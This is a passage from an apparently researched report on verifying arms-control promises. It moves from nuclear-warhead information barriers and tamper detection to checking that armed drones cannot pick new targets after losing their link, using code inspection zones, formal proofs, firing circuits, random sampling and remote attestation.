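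Each side's check of the device interferes with the other's. The host's engineers want to examine it in private, which gives them a chance to alter it. Inspectors want to take it apart after the measurement, when it may still contain secrets. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the compromise New START used for its simple neutron detectors. Inspectors who brought their own equipment sent it 30 days ahead, and the host could partly dismantle it for up to eight hours while an inspector watched. The host also stored the equipment between visits.

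If the host builds the device, it can include a "hidden switch", a secret way to make the device accept a fake warhead. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009) points out that the information barrier then hides evidence of the cheating along with the legitimate secrets. The physicist Alexander Glaser told Princeton Engineering, in *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light".

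### From the detector to a green light

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 so that the IAEA could permanently monitor surplus weapons plutonium, including intact warhead components whose shape was still secret. Shea (2001), then head of the IAEA's office for the project, wrote in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the partners had considered every possible measurement, and that all of them could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

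The partners' answer was a barrier called the AVNG. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, set out how it would work:

1. The host places a sealed container in a shielded chamber. The inspector never sees what is inside.
2. A germanium detector records the energies of the gamma rays, which show which isotopes are present. A second detector counts neutrons that arrive close together, which helps to establish the mass.
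3. A simple computer analyses the data. Its program is on a chip that nobody can rewrite, and it keeps the measurements only in memory that empties when the power goes off.
4. The computer compares the results with three agreed thresholds. It checks whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 (as in weapons-grade material), and whether the mass exceeds a set minimum.
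5. A one-way connection carries the three answers out to red and green lights.
6. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate "security watchdog" cuts the power and the data disappear.

The thresholds have to be fixed in advance. If inspectors could choose a new threshold for each measurement, they could halve the range of possible masses each time. For a component known to weigh between 2 and 6 kilograms, 12 measurements would give the mass to within a gram. Settings are even easier to discover this way. ArduPilot's link-loss parameter has eight documented values, so three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the one in use. A drone treaty would have to limit inspectors to one fixed question, such as whether the value was on a list of permitted ones.

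The AVNG also has an open mode, which displays the full data when the container holds a sample that isn't secret. An inspector can compare the display with the sample's known properties. But a cheating host could build a machine that gave correct results in open mode and false ones in secure mode. To prevent this, the designers used two computers, as Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features*. Only the control computer receives the signal that an item is secret. The measuring computer can send data to the control computer but receives nothing back, so it does the same calculation in both modes.

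A similar separation would be much harder to achieve in a drone, because an autopilot needs its position and the state of its radio link to fly.

### The demonstration at Sarov

American engineers built two early prototypes, in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. The engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because secure mode also hid the diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested letting only the host read the error codes, but the inspector would then have to accept the host's explanation for any failure.

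Russian engineers built the AVNG at a nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov and demonstrated it in June 2009. The American observers had to stay in a conference room outside the secure area. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues) reports that the observers followed the tests by telephone each morning and watched the video in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators over the phone to smile and wave at the camera, and gave them an airline baggage tag to show in that day's recording. They also chose one of the plutonium samples to measure.

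The AVNG showed the correct lights every time. A 3.5-kilogram sample of weapons-grade plutonium, for example, produced three green ones. The operators also opened a door during a secure measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and the system shut down as designed. Other Russian facilities had made and checked four plutonium samples for the tests. One weighed 2 kilograms and had an isotope ratio of 0.10, which put it exactly on both thresholds. Kondratov and colleagues describe measurements of only the other three, so the published results show that the machine could sort clear cases, but they don't show how it handled a borderline one.

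By then the Trilateral Initiative had been over for seven years. In 2002 the American and Russian governments declared that the study had fulfilled its mandate, and the three partners never met in that format again. *Verification Is Possible: Lessons From The Trilateral Initiative For Today* (Mayhew, 2021) lists what they left unsettled. They had not agreed on how the IAEA would authenticate the equipment, who would pay (one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year), or when monitoring could end for material no longer usable in weapons. They had developed the method only for plutonium, although many warheads also contain highly enriched uranium.

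The IAEA would still have to authenticate the AVNG for itself before using it. The American observers trusted it largely because they had helped specify it and had followed its construction for years. Inspectors from a country that had taken no part would have much less reason to trust it.

### A mock bomb in Norway

Britain and Norway started a similar project in 2007, the first between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They swapped roles for an exercise in June 2009, with Norway playing "Torland", a country dismantling a nuclear bomb, and Britain playing inspectors from "Luvania". The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) reports that the inspectors used a jointly designed information barrier four times as the bomb moved through dismantlement, and that it showed a green light each time.

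Both teams finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations, even though nobody had authenticated the equipment. Torland supplied it, and the players pretended that the checks had taken place. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

The exercise did not solve what the two governments call the initialization problem. The green lights were consistent with a bomb in the container but could not show that it was the bomb Torland had declared. Torland provided documents about the bomb's history, but a host can forge documents. An inspector checking a drone's parameter file would face the same problem, because even a perfect check would not show that the drone would use that file in a war.

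A later exercise, held in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, went worse. Norway inspected, and the British hosts were under instructions to put security first and not to volunteer help. They withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. According to the two countries' report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site and could not work out a suitable way to inspect it. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that confidence was also easily disrupted in a separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011.

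The high confidence in 2009 may therefore have come as much from the host's cooperation as from the equipment. The two governments warn that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in those hosts for confidence in the process. Military rivals would probably behave more like the hosts in 2010.

The British and Norwegian engineers then tested their barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. They also wrote two versions of its software to find out which was easier to authenticate. One was in the programming language Ada and the other was in assembly code, which is closer to the instructions the chip carries out. In 2015 they still described the barrier as a research tool.

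### Spare units and old chips

Joint design gives both sides a specification to check against, but the host could still build something different. Random selection reduces this risk. Suppose the host builds ten supposedly identical units, and the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the host has altered one unit, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will be picked for the measurement and escape detection. If the host has altered two or more, the inspectors will always take at least one of them apart.

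That calculation assumes that the inspectors can recognise an altered unit when they see one. A modern processor has billions of transistors, far too many to examine. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) instead uses an Apple IIe home computer. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. The manufacturer is also very unlikely to have hidden a back door for defeating warhead inspections, because nobody had imagined this kind of inspection at the time.

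Their device doesn't apply thresholds as the AVNG does. It compares each item with a template, a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as real. It records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 groups, and calculates

χ² = Σ (*M*<sub>i</sub> − *T*<sub>i</sub>)² / *T*<sub>i</sub>

where *M*<sub>i</sub> is the number in each group for the item and *T*<sub>i</sub> the number for the template. A large total means that the two objects differ. The measurement takes two to three minutes. Inspectors could reduce the initialization problem by choosing the template warhead at random from deployed missiles, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. But the template is itself secret, and somebody has to store it safely between inspections.

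A more recent paper, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), describes an analogue barrier, with no digital processor, that could tell highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium. To make it measure something else, an engineer has to change components in the circuit. Researchers can reconfigure a digital barrier without rebuilding it, so the analogue one is less convenient for them, but it is also harder to change secretly.

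Kütt and Glaser judged in 2019 that no information barrier had yet satisfied both the host and the inspector. A simpler processor has fewer places to hide a switch, but the detector, the power supply and the room also need checking.

### Catching a tampered detector

Vavrek and colleagues tested a way to check a whole instrument at once, using a form of fuzz testing, which means feeding a system random inputs and watching for unexpected behaviour. The inspector runs a secret sequence of random settings on a clean detector and records the results. The host then takes the detector for certification, and the two sides make the treaty measurement. When the detector comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence and compares the new results with the first set.

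Radioactive decay is random, so even an honest detector never gives exactly the same result twice. The researchers therefore calculated a score for each pair of measurements:

score = (1/*J*) Σ (*p*<sub>j</sub> − *p*′<sub>j</sub>)² / (*p*<sub>j</sub> + *p*′<sub>j</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>j</sub> and *p*′<sub>j</sub> are the first and second counts in each of *J* = 1,024 energy channels. Chance alone gives a score of about 1. If each channel normally recorded about 200 gamma rays, a 10 per cent increase would raise the score to about 2.

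They tried two attacks on a detector measuring radioactive caesium. In the first, hidden code added 10 per cent to the counts between 2 pm and 3 pm, the agreed inspection hour, so that the host could remove a tenth of a warhead's nuclear material undetected. The random settings included the computer's clock, which they varied between 1 pm and 4 pm. Of 100 measurements on the altered system, 38 crossed the alarm threshold of 2, compared with none on the clean system.

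In the second attack, the code checked for an unusual total count and adjusted the data to hide it. The researchers had raised the threshold to 4, probably because the detector's sensitivity had drifted, and this time 70 of 100 measurements crossed it. The clean system still produced one apparent false alarm. Both attacks replaced functions in a software library while the program ran, so a hash of the main program would not have detected them.

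These attacks were fairly easy to trigger. Code that activated only when it detected weapons-grade material would have stayed dormant during a test with caesium. Rare triggers are a problem for any random test. If a trigger covers a third of the possible settings, 100 tries will almost certainly find it, but if it covers one in a million, the chance of finding it is about 0.01 per cent. Vavrek and colleagues also expect the method to be less useful for information barriers, which output only one to six bits for the inspector to compare.

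Inspectors could try the same approach on a drone by feeding its autopilot random dates, positions and radio conditions and then cutting the link. But they would have no clean version to compare it with. Unlike the detector, which the inspectors owned before the host touched it, the drone belongs to the host from the start.

### Plutonium is harder to fake than a number

An information barrier could solve much of the secrecy problem for drones. It could confirm that a fallback setting was on the permitted list without revealing which setting the owner had chosen, how long the timeout was or anything else in the file. In discussing AI agreements, Baker counts similar privacy-preserving inspection methods among the main preparations for them.

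The barrier would do much less to show that the answer was true. A warhead's gamma rays come from the plutonium itself, so a host who wants a convincing fake has to find something that emits nearly the same radiation. That may mean giving up real plutonium, which is what the treaty is meant to achieve. A fallback setting emits nothing, so the barrier would have to get the number from the drone's own computer, which the owner could program to report a 1 while the aircraft flew with a 0. Building the barrier around a 6502 processor would not help, because the false number would come from the drone.

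The results of a warhead inspection also last longer than those of a drone inspection would. Once a container has passed, inspectors can seal it and return months later, and turning the plutonium back into a weapon would take a factory and skilled workers. A drone's owner could change its setting seconds after it passed. Inspectors could seal the data ports and battery connections of drones in storage. A broken seal would show that somebody had gained access but not what they had changed, and crews would have to break the seals before each flight.

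## Inspecting only the part of the software that can fire

A drone's computer can report false settings, so inspectors have to examine the software itself, but few armed forces would hand over all of it. In 2021, Mittelsteadt, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, proposed that inspectors should see only the parts of a weapon that control the use of force.

### Open zones and closed zones

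Mittelsteadt argues that inspectors don't need to see all of a drone's software. Many experts had assumed they would, because any unread part might hide a program that fires the weapon. Mittelsteadt says that a drone has separate subsystems for navigation, fuel, communications, targeting and firing, and an operating system that coordinates them. He sorts these into a "verification zone", where inspectors may read the code, and a "quarantine zone", which they may not look inside and assume contains AI whether or not it does.

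For an armed drone, the inspection would work like this:

1. The states agree in advance which subsystems carry out the decision to use force. The weapon-release subsystem has to be open, while fuel management can stay closed.
2. The inspector reads the code in the open zone and looks for AI.
3. The inspector traces every connection into that zone. If a closed subsystem can send a firing command, the drone fails, because an AI might be the sender. If commands can come only from open subsystems that lead back to a human, it passes.
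4. The inspector keeps a hash of the open code to compare on the next visit.

The third step is easier if all instructions have to pass through a single gate, which Mittelsteadt calls a verification checkpoint. Its code could be short enough for an inspector to understand. The checkpoint could also filter instructions, for example by accepting target coordinates from a closed navigation AI but rejecting an order to fire.

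The scheme assumes that states can agree on where in the machine the decision to fire takes place, and that they will keep their most secret technology out of the open zones and look for a technical edge elsewhere. Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide up this way, that a single gate may slow them down, and that opening code to foreigners creates a cybersecurity risk. He expects states to make the changes gradually as they develop new weapons, but some older drones might be adapted sooner. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a way to retrofit existing drones with software that monitors the messages they exchange with the ground station. The software is meant to stop hackers, but a monitor in that position is close to the kind of checkpoint the scheme requires.

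Mittelsteadt also suggests a quicker check: opening the weapon subsystem and looking for specialised AI chips. He regards this as only a first pass, because small drones can run AI on ordinary processors. Finding AI hardware also proves little, and less than when he wrote, because many ordinary processors now include circuits for AI.

To verify a promise about what a drone will do when it loses its communication link, inspectors would do better to trace where the drone gets its target than to check whether it uses AI. A drone programmed to dive on any radar signal can find and attack targets without AI, and the AI in another drone may only steer it around trees.

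### Four states and a missing arrow

The logic an inspector would need to read can be very small. Suppose a treaty copies the Pentagon's 2012 clause, so that a drone without a link may finish attacking a target its operator selected but may not find a new target. The drone is always in one of four states.

| State | Link | Target selected by operator | Weapon release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Working | None | Blocked |
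| B | Working | Yes | Allowed at that target |
| C | Lost | None | Blocked |
| D | Lost | Yes | Allowed at that target |

When the operator selects a target, the drone moves from A to B, and cancelling moves it back. Losing the link takes it from A to C or from B to D, and regaining the link reverses this. Nothing takes it from C to D. If a diagram of the software had an arrow from C to D, a drone that lost its link before it had a target could then acquire one, which the treaty forbids.

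The property to prove is that after link loss, the drone never releases a weapon at a target that an operator did not select earlier. For any target *x* and any time *t* after the link fails,

release(*x*, *t*) ⇒ select(*x*, *s*) for some earlier time *s*

where select(*x*, *s*) means that the operator selected *x* at time *s*. A fuller version would add that the operator had not cancelled the selection since.

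For a machine this small, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the software stores the selected target in one memory cell, which starts empty. Only one instruction can write a target into the cell, and it runs only when a genuine selection message arrives from the operator. The release instruction runs only if its target matches the cell. Losing the link writes nothing to the cell. So whatever order events happen in, the cell is either empty or holds a target the operator chose, and the drone cannot release a weapon at anything else. This proof covers every possible sequence of events, including any that a tester could miss even after trying a million.

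It also works without a timeout. Until the autopilot treated silence as link loss, the drone would still be in state A or B, but no target could enter the cell without a message from the operator. The timeout would matter for a weapon allowed to choose its own targets under human supervision, because that weapon has to detect when the supervision ends.

But the argument holds only if no other program can write to the cell, the drone can recognise a forged message, and the drone runs the code that the inspector read. The inspector also has to find every part of the software that reacts to link loss. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers might set the PX4 autopilot to respond after 60 seconds without a signal and a separate mission program to respond after 20. An inspector who examined only the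 autopilot would not know what the mission program did in the 40 seconds before the autopilot responded.

### What the HACMS aircraft showed

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematics to prove that software meets a precise specification. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried it on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Engineers rebuilt much of the software on a hobbyist quadcopter, then did the same for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

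*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, a 2018 paper by members of the team (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues), describes the work. One requirement was that the aircraft would "execute its no-communication behavior" if the link to the ground failed. This link-loss rule does not limit what the behaviour may be, so an aircraft programmed to hunt for targets after losing the link would satisfy it.

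The most useful part for an inspector is seL4, the small operating-system kernel on each aircraft's mission computer. It keeps programs apart and lets them communicate only through permitted channels. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that the compiled code follows its specification and enforces this separation. In the four-state example, a kernel like seL4 could guarantee that no other program writes to the memory cell.

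The team also used a tool that works with contracts, which state what each component guarantees if the others behave as specified. The tool checks whether these guarantees together ensure the property wanted for the whole system. The engineers used it to verify rules on which ground station could command Little Bird. A release gate could have a similar contract, guaranteeing that it never fires at a target missing from the cell.

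A Red Team of professional hackers had broken into the original Little Bird software within an hour. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study of the programme, they then had six weeks to attack the rebuilt version and could not break in. DARPA next gave them control of the camera software, but they could not break out of it into the rest of the system, even when the helicopter was flying with two test pilots aboard. Cofer and colleagues describe a flight test in which the rebuilt system blocked an attempt by compromised camera software to reroute the aircraft into forbidden airspace. DARPA (2025) wrote that nobody had successfully hacked the system since.

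The camera tests come close to Mittelsteadt's scheme, because the engineers assumed the worst about one closed program and relied on isolating it. But some of the system had no proof. Little Bird's flight computer ran a commercial operating system, which Cofer and colleagues considered acceptable because the seL4 computer stood between it and the outside world. They also had not formally verified most of the tool that assembled the final software. And any proof about software holds only if the processor works as specified.

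Such gaps matter more in arms control, where the suspected cheat owns the aircraft. The HACMS team assumed that an authorised user could give any command, including one that would destroy the aircraft, because it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military drone. A treaty on link loss would be meant to restrict that user. The isolation that confined the Red Team to the camera software would not stop an owner from replacing seL4.

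The size of the software also limits what can be formally verified. Little Bird's original mission computer ran 87,000 lines of code, and its flight computer ended up with about 40,000. Chambers and colleagues consider formal verification impractical for a whole drone system and suited only to well-defined parts. Mittelsteadt's small zones are therefore easier to verify, since a release gate might need only a few hundred lines. The tools have also been applied to more ordinary drones. Slides from Collins Aerospace (2025) describe ArduPilot-based mission software for uncrewed aircraft that runs on seL4.

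### When the target is only a number

The four-state proof represents each target by a label, such as "track 7". A separate program, the tracker, assigns that label to an object in the video. If the tracker moves the label from a truck to a bus, the drone can destroy the bus without violating the proven property.

Extending the proof to the tracker would require a mathematical definition of "the same truck" that holds from every angle, in any light and under camouflage. Nobody has one, which is why engineers train neural networks on examples instead. Researchers can prove narrower things about a network, such as that slightly changing the pixels of one picture will not change its output, but such a proof does not cover a picture of the same truck from the other side. Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, found the same difficulty in AI that advises commanders.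 Such systems often lack clear criteria for success, and an adversary can trick them into misclassifying their inputs.

An owner could exploit a gate that accepts selections only from the operator but takes the target's current position from closed tracking software. Suppose the operator selects a truck and the link then fails. The tracking software falsely reports that the truck has moved 500 metres. Every message looks proper, so the gate lets them all through and the drone dives on a different vehicle.

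How much inspectors have to trust therefore depends on the rule. If drones may finish attacks on selected targets, inspectors have to trust the tracker, which is the hardest part for them to check and the part the owner would least like to show. If drones must break off every attack, the tracker does not matter, and the gate only has to block release in state D as well as in state C. But that rule would stop many more attacks, as the earlier jamming example showed.

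### A firing circuit that waits for a person

Engineers could build the stricter rule into hardware. A small circuit would sit between the drone's battery and its fuze or bomb rack and keep the power off until a fresh command arrived from the operator. One way to make sure that the command is fresh would be:

1. The circuit generates a random number, and the drone's radio sends it to the operator.
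2. The operator presses a button, and the control station signs the number with the operator's private key.
3. The circuit checks the signature and turns the weapon's power on for 20 seconds.
4. The circuit discards the number, so nobody can record the command and use it again.

After the link is lost, no new permission can arrive, so the weapon cannot fire once the last permission expires, whatever the rest of the software does. This circuit would keep the weapon disabled until a person acted, whereas the fuze timer suggested by the mine rules would disable it only after it had been out of contact for long enough.

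American safety engineers already recommend much of this. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) calls for at least two separate messages, one to arm and one to fire, in the right order. Each should result from a distinct action, and they should not both originate in the vehicle. The guide also recommends isolating the weapon's power until somebody intends to fire, and keeping AI from subverting the safety features. It calls a gate that limits unpredictable software a "deterministic checkpoint" and notes that developers can verify the gate even if they cannot verify the AI behind it.

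The same guide shows how loosely a state could interpret such a rule. The "control entity" that sends the firing messages may be software. A vehicle that unexpectedly loses communication should go to a safe state, but the guide counts armed weapons as safe, "except to the enemy", when the vehicle is engaging a target. The guide's provisions are also only advice, which weapons buyers can decline to follow.

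States would find it hard to agree on how long each permission should last. A drone that loses its link 800 metres from a truck and flies at 100 kilometres an hour needs 29 seconds to reach it. A 20-second permission would prevent that attack. A 30-second permission would allow it, but would also allow an attack on anything else within about 830 metres, because the circuit cannot distinguish between targets.

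Inspectors could study the circuit's design and test sample boards without seeing any targeting software. But the owner could copy the operator's private key into a closed part of the drone, and the drone could then sign its own permissions. A key can be as short as 32 bytes, and inspectors would not find it in code they were not allowed to read. The states could instead create each key inside a tamper-resistant token that never reveals it, while inspectors watch. They would then have to make sure nobody put a token on board the drone.

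The circuit also works better for a drone that drops bombs than for one that crashes into its target. The second kind aims by steering, so its autopilot is part of the weapon. With its fuze disabled, it would do far less damage, but a heavy one could still kill people if it hit a crowd at speed.

### Cutting the link in front of an inspector

A live demonstration is less intrusive for the host, because inspectors do not need to read any code. Civil regulators already require something similar. The US Federal Aviation Administration set conditions for approving a delivery drone, the Flirtey F4.5 (FAA, 2022). If the drone loses its link, it must immediately and automatically carry out a safe, predetermined action, such as holding its position or landing. The manufacturer must state that action in the flight manual. It must also test a link failure at the most critical phase of flight and show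 that the drone does not escape control or leave its permitted area.

A treaty could copy the written declaration and the choice of the worst moment. For an armed drone, that moment might be just after its camera detects several decoy vehicles and before the operator selects one.

A few demonstrations would still be weak evidence, because faults can depend on exact timing. Chambers and colleagues ran 11,160 simulated flights of a search-and-rescue drone system, varying its flight mode, the conditions and the moment a command arrived. Only 77 runs failed, but from them the researchers identified seven genuine faults in how the system changed modes or handled emergencies. The system's developers had found just one of the seven in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

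In one of these faults, the drone ignored a human pilot who tried to take over during take-off. Every attempt in the first second failed, as did 65 per cent of those between one and five seconds, but none failed after that. An inspector who tested it only at six seconds would have missed the fault. These faults were honest mistakes in software meant to save lives, and a deliberately hidden fault would be harder to find.

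### Cars that behaved well in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars showed that software can be written to hide its normal behaviour during a test. For years the company sold cars with software that could detect an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the accusation public in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

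The regulators' instruments had worked properly, and the cars did meet the limit in the laboratory. A drone would have better evidence than a car of whether it was being tested. It could use its position, the date and the state of its radio, and it might also detect whether it was carrying a live warhead. Inspectors could vary some of these, but they could hardly reproduce wartime conditions.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by attaching measuring equipment to Volkswagens and driving them on ordinary roads. A rival government could not run the same kind of test on a military drone, because it cannot rent one as it could a car, and it would have to measure the drone's behavior in battle.

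Formal proof has an advantage here because it covers every possible input. If the code in the open zone behaved differently on a certain date or at a certain place, the proof would fail. The proof would not help if the owner loaded a different program after the inspectors left.

### Thirty drones out of 200

Inspectors would rarely be able to test every drone, so they would need to choose some at random. Suppose a base has 200 drones, the owner has altered 10 of them to hunt after link loss, and the inspectors test 30. The chance that their sample includes at least one altered drone is

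1 − C(190, 30) / C(200, 30) ≈ 0.81

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* drones from *n*. To raise the chance to 95 per cent they would need to test 51.

But the inspectors must also be able to detect an altered drone in the sample that day. The next table assumes that they have the same chance of detecting each altered drone in the sample.

| Chance that a test exposes an altered drone | Chance of exposing at least one in a sample of 30 |
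|---|---|
| 100% | 81% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 0% | 0% |

If the drones can recognise a test as reliably as Volkswagen's cars did, testing all 200 would be no better than testing 30. Testing more drones also wouldn't help if the owner plans to alter them only shortly before an attack. In that case, the inspectors would correctly report that all the drones complied, and the reversal time would determine how long that remained true.

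Sampling would work better for firing circuits than for software settings. If 10 drones lacked the circuit, the owner would have to install 10 boards before the inspectors reached them, which takes longer than correcting 10 settings.

### Too intrusive, and too easily undone

Altmann objects that software is easy to change after an inspection and that armed forces would consider the inspection itself much too intrusive.

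Verification zones partly answer the objection about intrusiveness. An inspector who reads a few hundred lines of release logic learns far less than one who reads 100,000 lines of flight and targeting software. Some of what the logic reveals would be public anyway, since anyone who read the treaty would know that a drone with no target becomes harmless when its link fails. But the code might contain mistakes an enemy could exploit. Mittelsteadt suggests showing inspectors a scrambled version that works the same way but is hard to understand, though he also reports DARPA's assessment that people could defeat the best such scrambling in about a day.

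This objection is therefore much stronger against some promises than others. A state that promises to break off every attack could prove it with a simple gate or circuit, perhaps one built to a design that both sides had published. To show that its drones attack only the targets selected before the link was lost, it would have to let inspectors examine its tracker too, and Altmann is probably right that armed forces would refuse.

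The objection about later changes is harder to answer. A stored hash would reveal a change to the open code, but not until the next visit. Mittelsteadt also proposes a sensor that monitors the faint radio emissions from a running computer, called Van Eck radiation, and raises an alarm if the pattern changes. In research funded by DARPA, a similar method detected more than 99 per cent of the malware that researchers injected into test systems. Mittelsteadt warns that ageing chips, power lines and radar jammers could alter the pattern.

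Such a sensor also might not detect a fallback setting before it takes effect. Until the link fails, a drone set to hunt after link loss may run exactly the same instructions as one set to return home. A protected chip that reported the stored settings would not have this weakness, if it could be trusted.

Altmann would still want states to accept base inspections and observers at military manoeuvres as supporting measures. Observers who were allowed to open the drones might notice that 200 of them were missing their firing circuits, but they would not notice if 200 had received new software overnight.

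## Remote attestation of a weapon's software and settings

A stored hash can show inspectors that a drone's software has changed, but only on their next visit. Remote attestation, in which a protected chip signs a report of what the device has loaded, would let them check from a distance. Companies already use this technique on laptops they own, to keep infected ones off their networks, but an inspecting state would be using it on a rival's weapons.

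Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) wrote *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The document divides remote attestation into several roles. The attester is the device that reports on itself, the verifier is the computer that judges the report, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. In an arms-control inspection, these would be the drone, the inspectors' computer and the inspecting government.

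### From power-on to a signed answer

For a drone, attestation could work like this:

1. The drone powers on and runs a tiny program from memory that nobody can rewrite. This program hashes the next one, the bootloader, and records the hash in the protected chip before starting it.
2. The bootloader hashes the autopilot program, the parameters and the mission file, records the result in the same way, and starts the autopilot. A tampered autopilot cannot erase the record, because the bootloader made it before the autopilot ran.
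3. The inspectors' computer sends a challenge, a long random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The chip signs the recorded hash together with the challenge, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. The inspectors' computer checks the signature, confirms that the challenge is the one it sent, and compares the hash with the value that both states approved.

If *F* is the firmware (the autopilot program), *P* the parameters, *M* the mission file and *n* the challenge, the drone sends *h* and a signature, where

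*h* = H(*F*, *P*, *M*) and signature = Sign(*h*, *n*)

The challenge stops the owner from recording one good answer and replaying it. It shows that the signature is new, but the signed hash may be old. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may have generated the values in a report long before signing them. A drone that measured its software at start-up on Monday could sign Monday's hash in reply to Friday's challenge.

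The report also has to come from something the autopilot's software cannot control. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, tested attestation for road vehicles. In their test, a small unprotected controller on the vehicle hashed its own firmware as the vehicle approached a junction and sent the result to a roadside computer. They point out that an attacker who replaced the firmware could program the replacement to send the expected hash.

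### Changing "return" to "continue"

Suppose a drone runs the PX4 autopilot, and its link-loss parameter, NAV_DLL_ACT, is set to "Return". The owner changes it to "Disabled". DeltaQuad's manual says this setting ignores the failsafe, so the drone will continue its mission when the link fails. The firmware and mission file stay the same. The next table shows what the inspectors would receive, using invented and shortened hashes.

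| What the chip measures | Hash with "Return" | Hash with "Disabled" | Change visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware only | 4e7a… | 4e7a… | No |
| Firmware and parameters | 91c3… | d05f… | Yes |
| Firmware, parameters and mission file | 2b88… | 76e1… | Yes |

In the first row, the signature is genuine and the report is accurate, but the report does not include the fallback setting. ArduPilot's *Complete Parameter List* describes parameters as values that a ground station can set by sending a message, so an owner could make a similar change by radio.

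A hash of every parameter could change after a flight even if nobody had touched the link-loss value, because autopilots store sensor calibrations and flight counters alongside their settings. Ground-station software has a similar problem when it checks whether its saved copy of a drone's parameters is up to date. *Fix loading from parameter cache*, a change to the QGroundControl program by Gagne, leaves parameters marked "volatile" out of the checksum. This is sensible in a tool for hobbyists, but if a treaty allowed the same exclusion, a state could mark its link-loss parameter as volatile and then change it without altering the checksum.

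The mission file is even harder to verify, because it changes with almost every flight and contains the operator's plan. If inspectors had to approve its exact hash, a rival would be approving each mission in advance. Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to accept any value in a set or range, but this does not work for a hash, which changes completely when one waypoint moves. The states could avoid the problem by agreeing on firmware that never selects a target after link loss, whatever the parameters and mission file contain. Inspectors would then need proof that the firmware behaves this way, and attestation would show only that the drone had loaded that firmware.

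### What two rivals would have to agree

Every correction to the firmware produces a new hash, which the other state would have to approve before the drone could pass attestation again. In a war, developers may need to change their software within days to cope with a new jammer, and few armies would let an enemy delay that. The problem would shrink if the states measured only the small program that controls weapon release and let the other software change freely.

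Rival states would also have to decide who makes the chip. A verifier normally relies on the manufacturer to vouch for it, but rivals are unlikely to share a manufacturer they both trust. A chip made by the weapon's owner might contain a secret way to sign false reports, while one made by the rival might disable the weapon or reveal its position. Designing the chip jointly, as in the warhead projects, could help, but those projects needed only a few machines, and a fleet of drones might need tens of thousands of chips.

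Inspectors could scan a random sample of chips, destroying them in the process, and compare their circuits with the agreed design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned chip with the code that describes its design among the research problems that still need work.

If a factory generates a drone's private key and copies it onto the chip, anyone who keeps another copy can sign false reports for that drone. It is safer for the chip to generate its own key pair and release only the public key. Even then, Birkholz and colleagues caution that somebody must protect the public key on its way to the verifier, because an attacker could replace it with their own. Inspectors would probably want to watch each chip generate its keys. At one minute per chip, 10,000 chips would take 167 hours, or just over four working weeks.

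Attestation would have to cover every processor that can fire the weapon. A drone may have separate processors for flying, tracking targets and controlling the fuze. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in large internet routers, where one main board collects signed reports from the others and passes them on. But an undeclared processor would send no report, and the other reports would not reveal it. To find one, inspectors would have to open a sample of drones and trace the wires to the fuze. They would also need to confirm which drone sent each report, since the owner could keep 200 compliant circuit boards on a shelf to send reports in place of 200 altered drones elsewhere.

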